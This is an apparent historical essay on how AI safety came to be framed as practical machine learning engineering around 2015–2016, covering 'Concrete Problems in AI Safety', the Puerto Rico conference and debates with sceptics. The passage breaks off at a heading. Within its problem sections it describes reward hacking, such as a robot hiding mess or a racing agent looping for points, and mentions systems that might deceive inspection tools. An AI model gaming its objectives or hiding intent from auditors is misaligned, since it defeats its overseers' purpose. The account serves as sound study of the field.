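# Presenting AI safety as ordinary machine learning engineering to win researcher support

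## How AI safety looked to machine learning researchers before 2016

AI safety research tries to stop artificial intelligence systems from doing harm that their makers did not intend. It has two origins. Engineers who build software for cars, aircraft and hospitals have long had to show that it will not fail in dangerous ways. Separately, writers and some scientists have speculated for more than a century about machines that escape human control. From about 2015, several people who took that second worry seriously chose to present AI safety as engineering. They described it as a set of practical problems in building machine learning systems (programs that learn from data instead of following hand-written rules) and illustrated it with failures of existing systems. They hoped, among other things, that this engineering framing would lead machine learning researchers to take up the subject.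 They thought those researchers needed persuading because of how the subject had looked to them until then.

### Four terms

A machine learning system has an objective function, a formula that scores how well it is doing. For a speech recogniser, the score might be the share of words it gets right. Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher, gave this example in a conversation that Conn introduced for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology (Conn, 2016, *Transcript*). He had just co-written the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

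An accident is unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from a poorly designed AI system, not from deliberate misuse. Amodei's example was a robot that earns points for moving a box across a room. Its objective function doesn't account for a vase in the way, so the robot has no incentive to avoid breaking it.

Superintelligence means an AI system far more capable than humans across almost all domains, one that would outdo even the best people at physics, programming and persuasion. A program that beats everyone at the board game Go but can do nothing else does not qualify.

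Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes civilisation-scale harm, up to human extinction. Taylor et al. (2016) imagine people asking an AI system for a cure for Parkinson's disease. The system plans to build many robotic laboratories, which would run experiments quickly and efficiently but badly damage the biosphere.

The laboratories example has the same problem as the vase example: the objective function leaves out something people care about. The system is far more powerful, though, and has far more in its way. A researcher could accept the similarity and still doubt that anyone would ever build such a powerful system.

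### Warnings from outside the field

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. By January 2013, its stated mission was to ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence would benefit society, and that month it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It had agreed to change its name when Singularity University took over its Singularity Summit, to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It did some market research before choosing a new name, and MIRI (2013) reported that researchers in particular said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". The institute therefore chose a deliberately bland name, and the change accompanied a shift towards technical research.

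The other main source of warnings was Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. It grew steadily more popular through 2015, while newspapers quoted Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates on the dangers of AI. Despite this attention, the field was tiny. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), an overview by the charity evaluator GiveWell, lists annual budgets of about $1 million each for MIRI and Bostrom's institute.

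Hardly any of these people did machine learning research, and researchers noticed. Amodei found the work of Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking, but he told Conn's listeners that they came from "outside the ML field". The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main scientific society in the subject, was blunter in a 2016 submission to the White House. It wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligent AI as Bostrom's book presents it, and it attributed the recent publicity to prominent people from other disciplines. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) includes excerpts from the submission.

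AI safety and machine learning researchers also differed in method, which probably mattered as much as credentials. Andrew Critch of MIRI described the difference in his own submission. Machine learning had recently advanced by building things and seeing what happened, which was often faster than working out the result from first principles. Critch thought this was a reckless way to approach a superintelligent machine, and wanted a theory that could predict such a machine's behaviour before anyone ran it, even in tests. That was a reasonable demand coming from MIRI, but to researchers trained in experiments it must have sounded like an invitation to work on a problem with no experiments to run.

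### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

AI researchers had already examined the question once themselves. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, then president of AAAI, convened a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. In the panel's terms of reference, AAAI promised a report on the "myths and potential realities" of anxieties about the long term. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, whose views on the matter later became famous, but not Yudkowsky or Bostrom.

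One of the panel's three groups covered "pace, concerns, control", including the loss of control over machines and the intelligence explosion, in which computers design more intelligent computers, which design still better ones. The second dealt with shorter-term problems, such as privacy and malicious software, and the third with law and ethics. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) reported that the panellists were sceptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and large-scale loss of control. The first group suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention back to "actionable, shorter-term challenges".

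Yet the panellists were already asking for safety research that didn't concern superintelligence. They agreed on the value of more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". Some also wanted technical work on the intelligence explosion, starting with a better definition of it.

It is unclear how much the scepticism should count as evidence, because the interim report gives no probabilities and very little argument. The closest it comes to a reason is a remark that AI scientists themselves openly called the pace of the field somewhat disappointing. Horvitz and Selman, the panel's chairs, made the remark while explaining their choice of venue. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, in California, where molecular biologists had gathered in 1975 to discuss the hazards of recombinant DNA. The chairs liked the association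 with scientific responsibility, but stressed that the biologists had met during a moratorium, with urgent decisions to make, and that AI researchers faced no such situation.

The panel's reassurance did not reach the public clearly. Panellists presented their discussions to colleagues at a large AI conference in July 2009, and ten days later the *New York Times* ran its story under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man".

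In slides for a talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman later recalled that warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel found them too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". Five years on, he thought a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds about how fast the field was moving. He attributed this mainly to machine perception, which had finally begun to work after more than fifty years. There was still no agreement on what to do. Selman doubted that a ban on underlying technologies such as face recognition could work, and preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as provable limits on their behaviour.

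Horvitz, meanwhile, turned the one-year panel into a study meant to last a century, hosted by Stanford University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) proposed eighteen topics for it, including loss of control. Horvitz openly discussed this possibility, including superintelligences that "would threaten humanity", and asked what research might clarify or reduce the danger. He also asked whether public anxiety about loss of control, which some considered premature or mistaken, might slow or shut down valuable AI research. This second concern explains much of the irritation that outside warnings caused.

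### Overpopulation on Mars

Ng expressed this irritation in the best-known way. He had taught AI at Stanford and built AI systems at Google, and by early 2015 he was chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interviewer asked him about the fears of Musk and Hawking. Ng replied that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. With luck, people might colonise Mars in some hundreds of years, and overcrowding there might then be a terrible problem, but it was "just not productive to work on that right now".

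He saw no realistic way for the software he and his colleagues were shipping to lead to anything malevolent. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and cited translation as evidence. Systems like Baidu's had processed far more parallel English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He said the effect on jobs was a bigger worry.

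Ng kept using the comparison. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) quotes a short version: "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." His answer on Quora made the same comparison with "evil superintelligence" in place of killer robots.

These remarks rely heavily on the idea of evil robots. Nate Soares of MIRI complained in 2016 that researchers' long-term worries had little to do with the film plot in which a machine becomes conscious and rebels. They feared a system that would pursue its programmed goals too effectively when those goals were not quite what anybody meant. Ng's point about timing addresses that fear, since nobody can usefully fix a machine whose design is unknown, and it is a stronger argument than his remarks about malice and sentience, which don't address it.

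In December 2015, Ng took part in a symposium on machine learning's effects on society at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Krakovna (2015), in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning*, reports that he compared worrying about AI risk to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri. He argued that predictions beyond five years are useless because even the best forecasters cannot see that far ahead. Murray Shanahan, one of the organisers, replied that total uncertainty beyond five years would also leave no grounds for ruling out general AI, a system with the breadth of human intelligence, within twenty years.

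Ng was also milder in person than in print. At the same event, he said that long-term safety did not appeal to him but that someone should be working on it. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook, likewise thought human-level AI too distant to spend time on, and saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, disagreed with both men and called AI safety "both overblown and underemphasized". Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, judged that few AI researchers had been worried about safety at the start of 2015, but that by December most would at least accept that it was better to work on it sooner than later. She and Krakovna both wrote for the Future of Life Institute, which wanted that shift and had helped to organise the symposium, so their accounts may be too optimistic.

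The organisers also wanted the event to draw the machine learning community into public discussion. Their announcement, *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), warned that the field could otherwise become a victim of that discussion, as genetic engineering had.

### The White House workshops of 2016

In the early summer of 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy ran a series of public workshops on AI with universities and other partners. Conn watched four of them. In the August conversation with Amodei, she recalled that speaker after speaker insisted on discussing only short-term issues. They did not want to worry about advanced AI, and "definitely didn't want to think about superintelligence". But when they described their own research, she said, they brought up control, transparency and bias. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and had attended one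 of the workshops, said he had seen the same thing there and in many other conversations about AI.

The two observers noticed that researchers were already working on some of the problems that worried people about the distant future, but described them differently. The speakers were not contradicting themselves, because someone can study how to keep control of a delivery drone without holding any view on superintelligence. The evidence is limited, since Conn offered no count and both observers worked for organisations concerned with catastrophe.

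Written evidence from the same months supports them. The AAAI submission that dismissed Bostrom's scenario also called for a new, publicly funded discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". It said that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, and it warned that AI can make decisions faster and on a broader scale than people can monitor. The AI section of the Association for Computing Machinery, another professional body, thought superintelligence was decades away and perhaps impossible, and feared that exaggerated hopes would lead to a backlash against research.

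AAAI's claim about what "most AI researchers" believed needs some care. The White House's final report cites a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents thought human-level general AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, and most expected it to eventually surpass human intelligence. Researchers could evidently be sceptical of Bostrom's scenario without believing that such machines were impossible.

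In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the National Science and Technology Council agreed with sceptics that machines with broad intelligence at or above the human level were very unlikely within twenty years. It also argued that government policy in the near and medium term should be almost the same whether or not fears of superintelligence were justified. The government should address the security, privacy and safety risks already visible and fund research on longer-term capabilities. MIRI, which took those fears seriously, called the result "very promising".

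People who agreed on what to work on next could still disagree about its purpose and how to talk about it. They took four positions. One group held that safety research should start from the failures of present systems, where researchers can define a problem and test a solution. The organisers of the 2015 Puerto Rico conference wanted to build a consensus among researchers first. Others argued that people who fear superintelligence should say so openly, even if it damages their reputations. And some researchers maintained that making present systems safe is worth doing even without the threat of a catastrophe.

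## The case for starting from failures of present systems

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published in June 2016, set out the case for starting from the failures of present systems. Six researchers wrote it. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group. John Schulman was at OpenAI, a research laboratory then only months old, Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford and Paul Christiano was at Berkeley. Machine learning researchers had dismissed Bostrom and Yudkowsky as outsiders, but it was hard to dismiss these six in the same way.

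### The argument of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) argues early on that people can discuss accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective function. Much of the public discussion had focused on such scenarios, which the paper says can make the discussion needlessly speculative and imprecise, as critics had already complained. The paper considers it "usually most productive" to treat accident risk as a set of practical, though often quite general, problems with modern machine learning techniques.

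This argument about how to discuss accidents does not depend on any estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Someone can accept it whether they expect superintelligence within a few decades or think superintelligence is impossible. The six researchers also expected the same problems to matter more as AI systems grew more capable and took on more important work.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also explained, without appealing to superhuman machines, why the subject was becoming urgent. Researchers were making rapid progress in reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a reward and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of it. They were putting such systems into more complicated environments and giving them more autonomy. A speech recogniser can do only limited damage because it just hands its output to a person, whereas a system that runs an industrial process can do harm before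 anyone can step in.

### One robot and five problems

The paper uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot as its example and sorts the robot's possible accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have written the wrong objective function, may have the right one but be unable to evaluate it often enough, or may have the right one and still get bad behaviour from the learning process.

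Negative side effects come from a wrong objective, as in the examples of the broken vase and the laboratories that wreck the biosphere. The designer wrote "perform this task" but meant "perform this task subject to common sense". Amodei and colleagues note that others had already discussed a version of the problem under the name "low impact agents".

Reward hacking, scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose, also comes from a wrong objective. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its vision or cover the mess with something opaque. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" calls this a generalisation of wireheading, an older term for an agent tampering with its own reward signal.

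Scalable oversight concerns an objective that takes too much effort to check. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask everyone in the office about every object. This problem reflects an older worry that people will be unable to supervise a machine that does more than they can follow. *Core Views on AI Safety*, published by Anthropic, the AI company that Amodei and Olah later helped to found, makes this larger worry explicit with a comparison to chess. A novice can hardly spot a grandmaster's bad moves, though a grandmaster easily spots a novice's.

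The last two problems arise during learning. Safe exploration is the problem of letting the robot try out mopping strategies without ever putting a wet mop into an electrical socket. Fear of an irreversible mistake also led Critch to want a theory of superintelligent machines before anyone ran one. Robustness to distributional shift concerns what happens when the robot leaves the setting it learned in, such as when it moves from an office to a factory floor.

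Amodei gave three examples of distributional shift, from small to large in scale, in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, an interview with Robert Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2017). In the first, Google's photo software labelled a Black person a gorilla because its training photographs of people had mostly shown white people. In the second, someone trains an artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a simulation and then releases it into the real world. In the third, a superintelligence starts building a shell around a star to collect its energy, having never built one before.

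Of the five problems, researchers had already written a good deal about safe exploration and distributional shift, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly reviewed that work. It found much less on side effects and reward hacking, the two problems closest to what Bostrom's readers feared. The list therefore put unfamiliar worries beside familiar ones and described them all in the same vocabulary.

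"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" shows the benefit of the smaller scale in its treatment of side effects. One remedy is to penalise a robot for changing its environment, which requires a measure of change. The simplest is the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and its initial state, $s_0$. A robot that minimised this distance would resist all change, including changes made by people. A better measure compares what happens with what would have happened if the robot had stood still, but standing still can itself cause harm if the robot is in the middle of carrying a heavy box. Both measures also depend on how the designer describes the room. A spinning fan, for example, can count as constant or as always changing.

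Another remedy is to penalise an agent for having influence. One information-theoretic measure of influence is empowerment, the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how precisely the agent can control what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million homes adds only one bit of empowerment, since the agent can either press it or not. A robot penalised for empowerment might also smash the vase today to remove the option of smashing it tomorrow. Amodei and colleagues had no solution, but they had turned a vague fear that machines would damage everything outside their goals into candidate formulas, each with a definite flaw that someone could try to repair.

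### Experiments give feedback

One reason to start from failures of present systems is that researchers learn more from problems they can test. Amodei came to safety through his work on speech recognition at Baidu. A system trained on 10,000 hours of American speech could be nearly perfect for Americans and terrible for someone with a British or Indian accent, and it gave no warning when it failed. He wanted general principles for preventing such failures instead of a separate patch for each product.

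He told Wiblin that nobody can study AGI directly, because nobody can build it. Scientists with a question about the future usually look for something conceptually similar that they can test now, and he proposed to do the same. In the conversation that Conn introduced, he described the loop to Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute: suspect a problem, test for it, find that the system has one part of it and not another, and try again. Long chains of reasoning can easily go wrong without anyone noticing if no experiment tests them.

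Amodei gave Wiblin the example of a video game in which boats race round a course. The game awards points for hitting targets along the way, and the AI system found a small lagoon full of them. It circled there collecting points and never finished the race. Amodei admitted that this was the correct solution to the problem as posed. He was interested in how hard it had been to foresee the behaviour by reading the reward function, and how a small change in the reward can produce a large change in behaviour. People who warned about superintelligence had been arguing much the same thing for years, but the boat race was an example anyone could watch.

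The argument works only if weak systems fail in the same ways that strong ones will. Amodei thought they largely would. He told Baum that Bostrom's scenarios are what happens when the paper's problems occur in a system more powerful than humans. He was less sure that the paper's list of problems was complete. He told Wiblin that some dangers are almost certainly specific to powerful systems, but he doubted that anyone could identify them yet and preferred to start with the dangers people could identify.

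He also conceded that short-term work might fail to generalise, but this did not worry him. If the work proved irrelevant to AGI, he would still have done some useful machine learning, and safety research would have had to wait. This reasoning wrongly assumes that waiting was the only alternative. MIRI was pursuing a more theoretical one, and even had a research agenda built around machine learning. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year, starts from the premise that future general systems may share many qualities with present ones, and then lists six potential problems with "highly capable AI systems". So researchers can believe that present techniques are informative and still talk openly about powerful machines.

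### A researcher can write a paper about it

Ng had said that working on evil AI was not yet productive. Many less dismissive researchers had similar doubts. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), by Christiano and Greg Brockman, acknowledged that machine learning researchers had wondered how much safety research could be done today. Amodei found that many of his colleagues at OpenAI cared about long-term safety but did not see what to do about it now.

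The paper gave researchers something to work on. It collected work scattered across the literature and proposed experiments for each problem, and OpenAI was already building some of the problems into Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Amodei told Baum that even Oren Etzioni, a prominent sceptic about long-term risk, had praised the paper. Amodei attributed the warm reception to posing a problem so that "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". Researchers could do this work without changing their minds about when human-level AI would arrive, so the paper addressed Ng's objection without disputing his timing.

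*Conversation with Dario Amodei* (2017) is Jeff Kaufman's account of a talk they had while Kaufman was investigating superintelligence risk. Amodei told him that safety work should be worth doing as machine learning research even for someone who gave no thought to the long term. He also said that the field had many more promising directions than researchers, so what people explored depended heavily on their interests. If he was right, making a topic attractive could change how much work it received.

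Amodei noticed a drawback to this professional appeal within a year. He, Christiano and several others had just published a method for learning from human preferences, partly to show colleagues what concrete safety work looked like. Some colleagues saw the point at once, but others told him that it was machine learning work and that they couldn't see how it connected to AGI. He responded by writing another paper to explain the connection. But one more paper does not change the fact that a problem that looks exactly like ordinary machine learning will attract people who take it for ordinary machine learning.

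### Sceptics will listen

The last reason is tactical. Amodei told Wiblin that most machine learning researchers misunderstood AI safety, thinking it was about machines rising up malevolently against their makers. Those who knew better still worried that talk of safety would feed such fears. He called this "a silly state of affairs" and said that people doing the research shouldn't constantly mention AGI.

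Google's announcement took the same approach. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as very hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine learning research. Yet he also told readers that the five problems were long-term research questions, "minor issues today" that would be important for future systems. Olah was mildly reticent in leaving out extinction and superintelligence, but he did not present cleaning robots as the reason for the paper.

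### How deliberate the strategy was

In 2016, the six authors said little about wanting to make safety respectable, though that aim is easy to infer from all this. OpenAI hoped that the problems would inspire more people to work on AI safety, and welcomed the collaboration between institutions. That doesn't establish whether anyone chose the framing to recruit them.

Two of Amodei's phrases are weaker evidence than they seem that he chose his framing to win over an audience. When he told Baum, in Conn's transcript, that his difference with the safety community was "more tactical", he was talking about which problems to attack first, since he went straight on to the value of the empirical feedback loop. When he spoke to Wiblin of an "explicit strategy", he meant connecting short-term problems to long-term ones, with researchers updating their techniques as systems became more powerful. His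 remark about AGI in every other word comes closer to an admission, though he gave a scientific reason for it, that nobody can experiment on a machine that does not exist.

A funder's endorsement adds a little to the case. Holden Karnofsky, who led the grant-making Open Philanthropy Project, recommended the paper in a note also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Karnofsky, 2016). He recommended it to anyone who wanted a sense of how tractable the risks from advanced AI were, and as a guide to the research he would most like to fund. His organisation's case for the cause already included technical problems that people could work on immediately and the hope of increasing the number who did. The paper plainly suited this funder, but Karnofsky disclosed that four of its six authors were "friends and technical advisors" of his organisation. Nothing in his note suggests that he commissioned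 the paper or had a say in its framing.

The best evidence came years later in *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among Anthropic's founders that the company recorded. One founder who had worked on the paper called it "almost a kind of political project", at a time when many people did not take safety seriously. The aim was to collect problems that people agreed were reasonable, many of them already in the literature, and to find credible authors at several institutions. The same founder had also talked to about twenty researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it.

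This shows that at least one author wanted legitimacy. The speaker was looking back after seeing how the field turned out, and people tend to tidy up their motives in hindsight, but the twenty conversations are a specific thing to remember. The speaker did not claim that anyone had hidden a belief. Amodei told Wiblin a year after the paper that he could see no reason in principle why an AGI could not destroy humanity. He disagreed with people at MIRI who thought this was the default outcome, and guessed that it was perhaps more likely than not that ways to make AGI safe would become clear as it approached. He also had a substantive reason to avoid the word "superintelligence", which was that nobody knew whether machines would shoot past the human level. He was willing to say in an interview what he left out of the paper, and his stated beliefs fitted the paper's framing reasonably well.

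The founder thought the paper's list of five problems had not held up well and that these were "not really the right problems". In Coconote's transcript of the same conversation, the founder still calls the paper an important moment, if it is seen as an exercise in building consensus that there was something real to take seriously. If the founder is right, the tactical reason for starting from present failures has held up better than the epistemic one, which was that experiments would keep researchers on the right problems. Perhaps experiments did this by showing later researchers where the first list was wrong, but then the method deserves the credit rather than the five problems.

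### Safety as a part of good machine learning

Amodei thought of safety as a neglected area of machine learning, while Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's team for safe and robust AI, did not regard it as a separate area. Kohli argued this in an interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019).

Kohli described machine learning as a translation service. People specify what they want, usually with a set of examples, and training translates that specification into a system that is supposed to behave accordingly. The examples never cover everything, so the system may learn something else. A network that labels photographs very accurately can mistake a school bus for an ostrich after a slight change to the image. Researchers have studied this problem, generalisation, since the field began. Kohli saw whether a system generalises and whether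 it is safe as the same question, and he concluded that machine learning and robustness "are not different from each other".

Kohli rejected the idea that safety is a tax on progress. He gave the example of two people driving around the world, one of them without a seat belt. Over a kilometre the belt hardly matters, but over the whole distance the driver who wears it is much more likely to arrive. Wiblin compared safety to bridge building, where the builders do not leave it to a separate profession to keep bridges from falling down, and Kohli agreed.

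Ordinary testing gives a network one input at a time. Kohli wanted to check infinitely many at once by describing the whole set compactly, just as four walls, a floor and a ceiling enclose every point in a room. His team could then work out what the network might do with any input in the set. Another method uses the results of earlier tests to choose the next one, searching for the worst failure. DeepMind's long-term safety group shared techniques with Kohli's team, and he thought the two groups' problems were "quite similar" at the basic level. He made one clear exception, for the language in which people state what they want from a system. A narrow system needs only a narrow language, but nobody knows what language would be enough for a machine that can attempt any task.

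If Kohli is right, every good machine learning researcher already does some safety research, so the engineering framing is no longer a way to introduce people to it, and there is no need to ask what those researchers believe about superintelligence.

### Christiano's reply

Wiblin put these views to Christiano, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems". *Kohli episode discussion in 80K's Christiano interview* (Bensinger, 2019) reproduces his answer. Christiano agreed that making AI systems do what people want is tightly linked to making them more capable, but he did not agree that this removes the distinction between safety research and other AI research.

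Christiano argued that some work mainly changes when things become possible, while other work changes the course of development. If all AI research speeds up in proportion, the same events happen sooner, including the dangerous ones. Almost by definition, then, the average piece of AI research does nothing to change the course of development. Making a random product work better helps with safety problems but also brings them closer, and Christiano thought these effects roughly cancelled out. Bensinger was more pessimistic and would have considered a general acceleration bad.

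Christiano also separated failures that stop a product from being useful from failures that could damage civilisation's long-term prospects. An assistant that misunderstands its instructions is a bad product, so its makers have a strong reason to fix it. He worried more about a system that understands very well what people want but isn't trying to help them get it. He advised people who care about the long run to look for problems that companies can make money soon without solving. He said of choosing a problem, "I definitely think you can have a pretty big impact by being fussy".

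Christiano saw value in Kohli's research. He was enthusiastic about adversarial testing and formal verification because they might teach a system about a catastrophe that has never occurred in its data, which ordinary training can't do. But he was less optimistic than Kohli sounded, and put the chance of losing most of the value of the future in the tens of percent.

Christiano's argument is stronger than Kohli's. Kohli shows that nobody can build good AI systems without some safety work, but it does not follow that all work on good AI systems makes the future safer. The seat belt example obscures this because drivers risk being hurt in a crash themselves, which is reason enough to buckle up. Amodei had given part of the answer two years earlier, when Kaufman asked why altruists should work on research that industry wanted anyway. He replied in *Conversation with Dario Amodei* that transparency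 and safety were difficult and had short-term benefits but larger long-term ones, so companies would tend to invest too little in them. That justifies starting from present failures, provided that researchers consider later failures when choosing which present ones to study.

### Later versions of the case

By 2019 Olah had a more ambitious plan than a list of problems. It centred on interpretability, the study of what a trained neural network has learned and how it works inside. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, described the plan in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after much discussion with Olah. Hubinger warned that the account was his own interpretation, and Olah thanked him for writing it up.

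Olah hoped above all that interpretability would let developers audit a system before releasing it. His team at OpenAI practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network and another had to find the change by inspecting the network, without looking at its mistakes. The altered network might, for example, classify pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Hubinger added that this kind of auditing could help a good deal as long as the system was not actively trying to deceive the tools.

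Olah also wanted to change machine learning itself. Researchers mostly made progress by trying things until a benchmark score went up, and he wanted them to design systems they understood. Once they were used to understanding their systems, they would be alarmed when they didn't, so here the engineering framing was meant to produce concern as well as to avoid putting people off. Someone who has only seen bridges made from piles of wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger one, but after seeing an engineer calculate the loads, they would notice if the calculation was missing.

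Olah saw that interpretability could attract researchers because it needed less computing power than training the largest models, offered plenty of easy discoveries, and appealed to traditional scientific virtues. But universities hired and promoted people for papers that beat a benchmark, so he founded *Distill*, a journal that published explanations and visualisations in a form that academics would cite and count. He also hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who were used to tracing circuits in complicated things they had not designed. He accepted that better understanding would probably speed up capabilities too, but bet that the benefits would be larger.

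Interpretability did become a substantial field. In a later essay, Amodei recalled that people had assumed for decades that neural networks were inscrutable, and named Olah as one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding them.

Schulman and Steinhardt meanwhile helped update the 2016 list in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), written with Carlini and others. It presents four problems "ready for research": withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering machine learning systems, and reducing deployment hazards. The paper justifies a new roadmap by pointing to the arrival of large-scale models and the use of machine learning where mistakes have serious consequences, and it compares machine learning with other powerful technologies for which safety is a priority. It follows the form of "Concrete Problems" but covers more than accidents.

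By 2024, the preference for testable work had spread among safety researchers. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews about the field, found that interpretability and black-box evaluations, which test a system from the outside, were among the research directions that excited respondents most. Asked what mistakes the safety movement had made, respondents commonly cited relying too much on theoretical argument and putting people off with weird or extreme views. There was no consensus, and other respondents had quite different complaints.

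Amodei and Olah kept the experimental method but became much more open about the dangers of advanced AI. Anthropic, which they co-founded, now warns that the consequences could be "dire" if an AI system is much more competent than human experts and has goals that conflict with human interests.

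## The case for building consensus first: the 2015 Puerto Rico conference and open letter

A year and a half before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave machine learning researchers problems to work on, the Future of Life Institute tried another way of reaching them. It first wanted well-known researchers to say publicly that AI safety deserved work, and it put most of the problems in an attachment to its open letter.

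The case for building consensus first is that academic careers depend partly on what colleagues think of a topic. A researcher interested in safety still needs a supervisor, reviewers and eventually a job, and the people who grant these things judge a topic partly by who else works on it. If researchers think their colleagues find the subject cranky, those who are privately interested will keep quiet, which confirms the impression. A better argument about superintelligence does little about this, because it persuades people one at a time and leaves each of them just as nervous about what the others think. On this view, public endorsement by a respected colleague has to come first, because it lets everyone see that the subject has become acceptable.

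At a later conference, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Slate Star Codex, heard a story that illustrates the problem. He retold it in *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017). A postdoc had hidden his interest in AI safety from his professor, then learned that the professor was also researching it in secret. The story may have been embellished, but neither man in it needed more arguments for taking AI safety seriously.

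### Four days in San Juan

The conference took place in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Conn (2015), a review of the institute's year, put attendance at about 80, including AI researchers, industry leaders and experts in economics, law and ethics. The institute admitted no journalists and, according to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, did not make the event public until it was over. It also imposed Chatham House rules, which it took to mean that nobody would share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. The organisers wanted candid discussion, and the secrecy also made attending less risky for anyone worried about their reputation, since no newspaper could quote them speculating about an intelligence explosion.

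The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists a scientific organising committee of eleven, nine of them from AI research or AI companies. They included the three founders of DeepMind; Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the AAAI panel; and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and the institute's president, was also on the committee. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the conference but were not on the committee.

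The guests listed in the biographies in Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) include a Google engineer who worked on machine learning, a law professor who specialised in robots, and a MIRI researcher who did mathematics on "Friendly AI". Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student, and Jacob Steinhardt also attended. Both later helped write "Concrete Problems".

The programme approached superintelligence gradually. Saturday afternoon was about jobs. On Sunday morning the speakers discussed whether and when anyone would create human-level AI, with instructions in the programme to leave the question of whether machines would have goals until four o'clock. A three-hour session on "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" followed, with talks by Bostrom, Selman, Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, the Skype founder who helped to pay for the conference, and a panel that included Yudkowsky.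 Monday morning was about law. The organisers had placed the most controversial topic between safer ones, but they listed it openly on the timetable.

The institute's stated goal was to identify research that would help people enjoy the benefits of AI "while avoiding pitfalls". Tegmark explained the aim more frankly in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*. SuperSummary's study guide to the book quotes him as saying that the organisers wanted to move the conversation "from worrying to working". They wanted people to stop bickering about how worried to be and agree on projects that could start at once. According to the guide, the main purpose of the conference was to make AI safety more mainstream, and its climax was the announcement of Musk's donation, which paid for a round of research grants. Tegmark was writing two years later about something he considered a success, but his plan made sense because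 people can agree on a project without agreeing on how worried to be.

Conn wrote that relatively few AI researchers had been thinking about safety before the conference, and that by the end "essentially everyone" had signed an open letter calling for research on it. But she worked for the institute, and the signatories had all accepted an invitation to a conference on the subject. Tilli (2015), a participant not listed as an organiser, also treats the letter as the product of the conference. Writing in *Slate*, she describes it as asking for "a change in A.I. research priorities".

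Tegmark reported in *Let's Get Prepared!* (2015) that most of the AI researchers in the room put the odds of human-level AI within their lifetimes above 50 percent. He also wrote that they "laughed hard" when someone mentioned the claim that people who worry about AI don't understand how computers work. Amodei's description of Bostrom and Yudkowsky as outsiders was accurate, but it was no longer an objection to the worry itself once the people who wrote the textbook were helping to organise the discussion.

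### What the letter asks for

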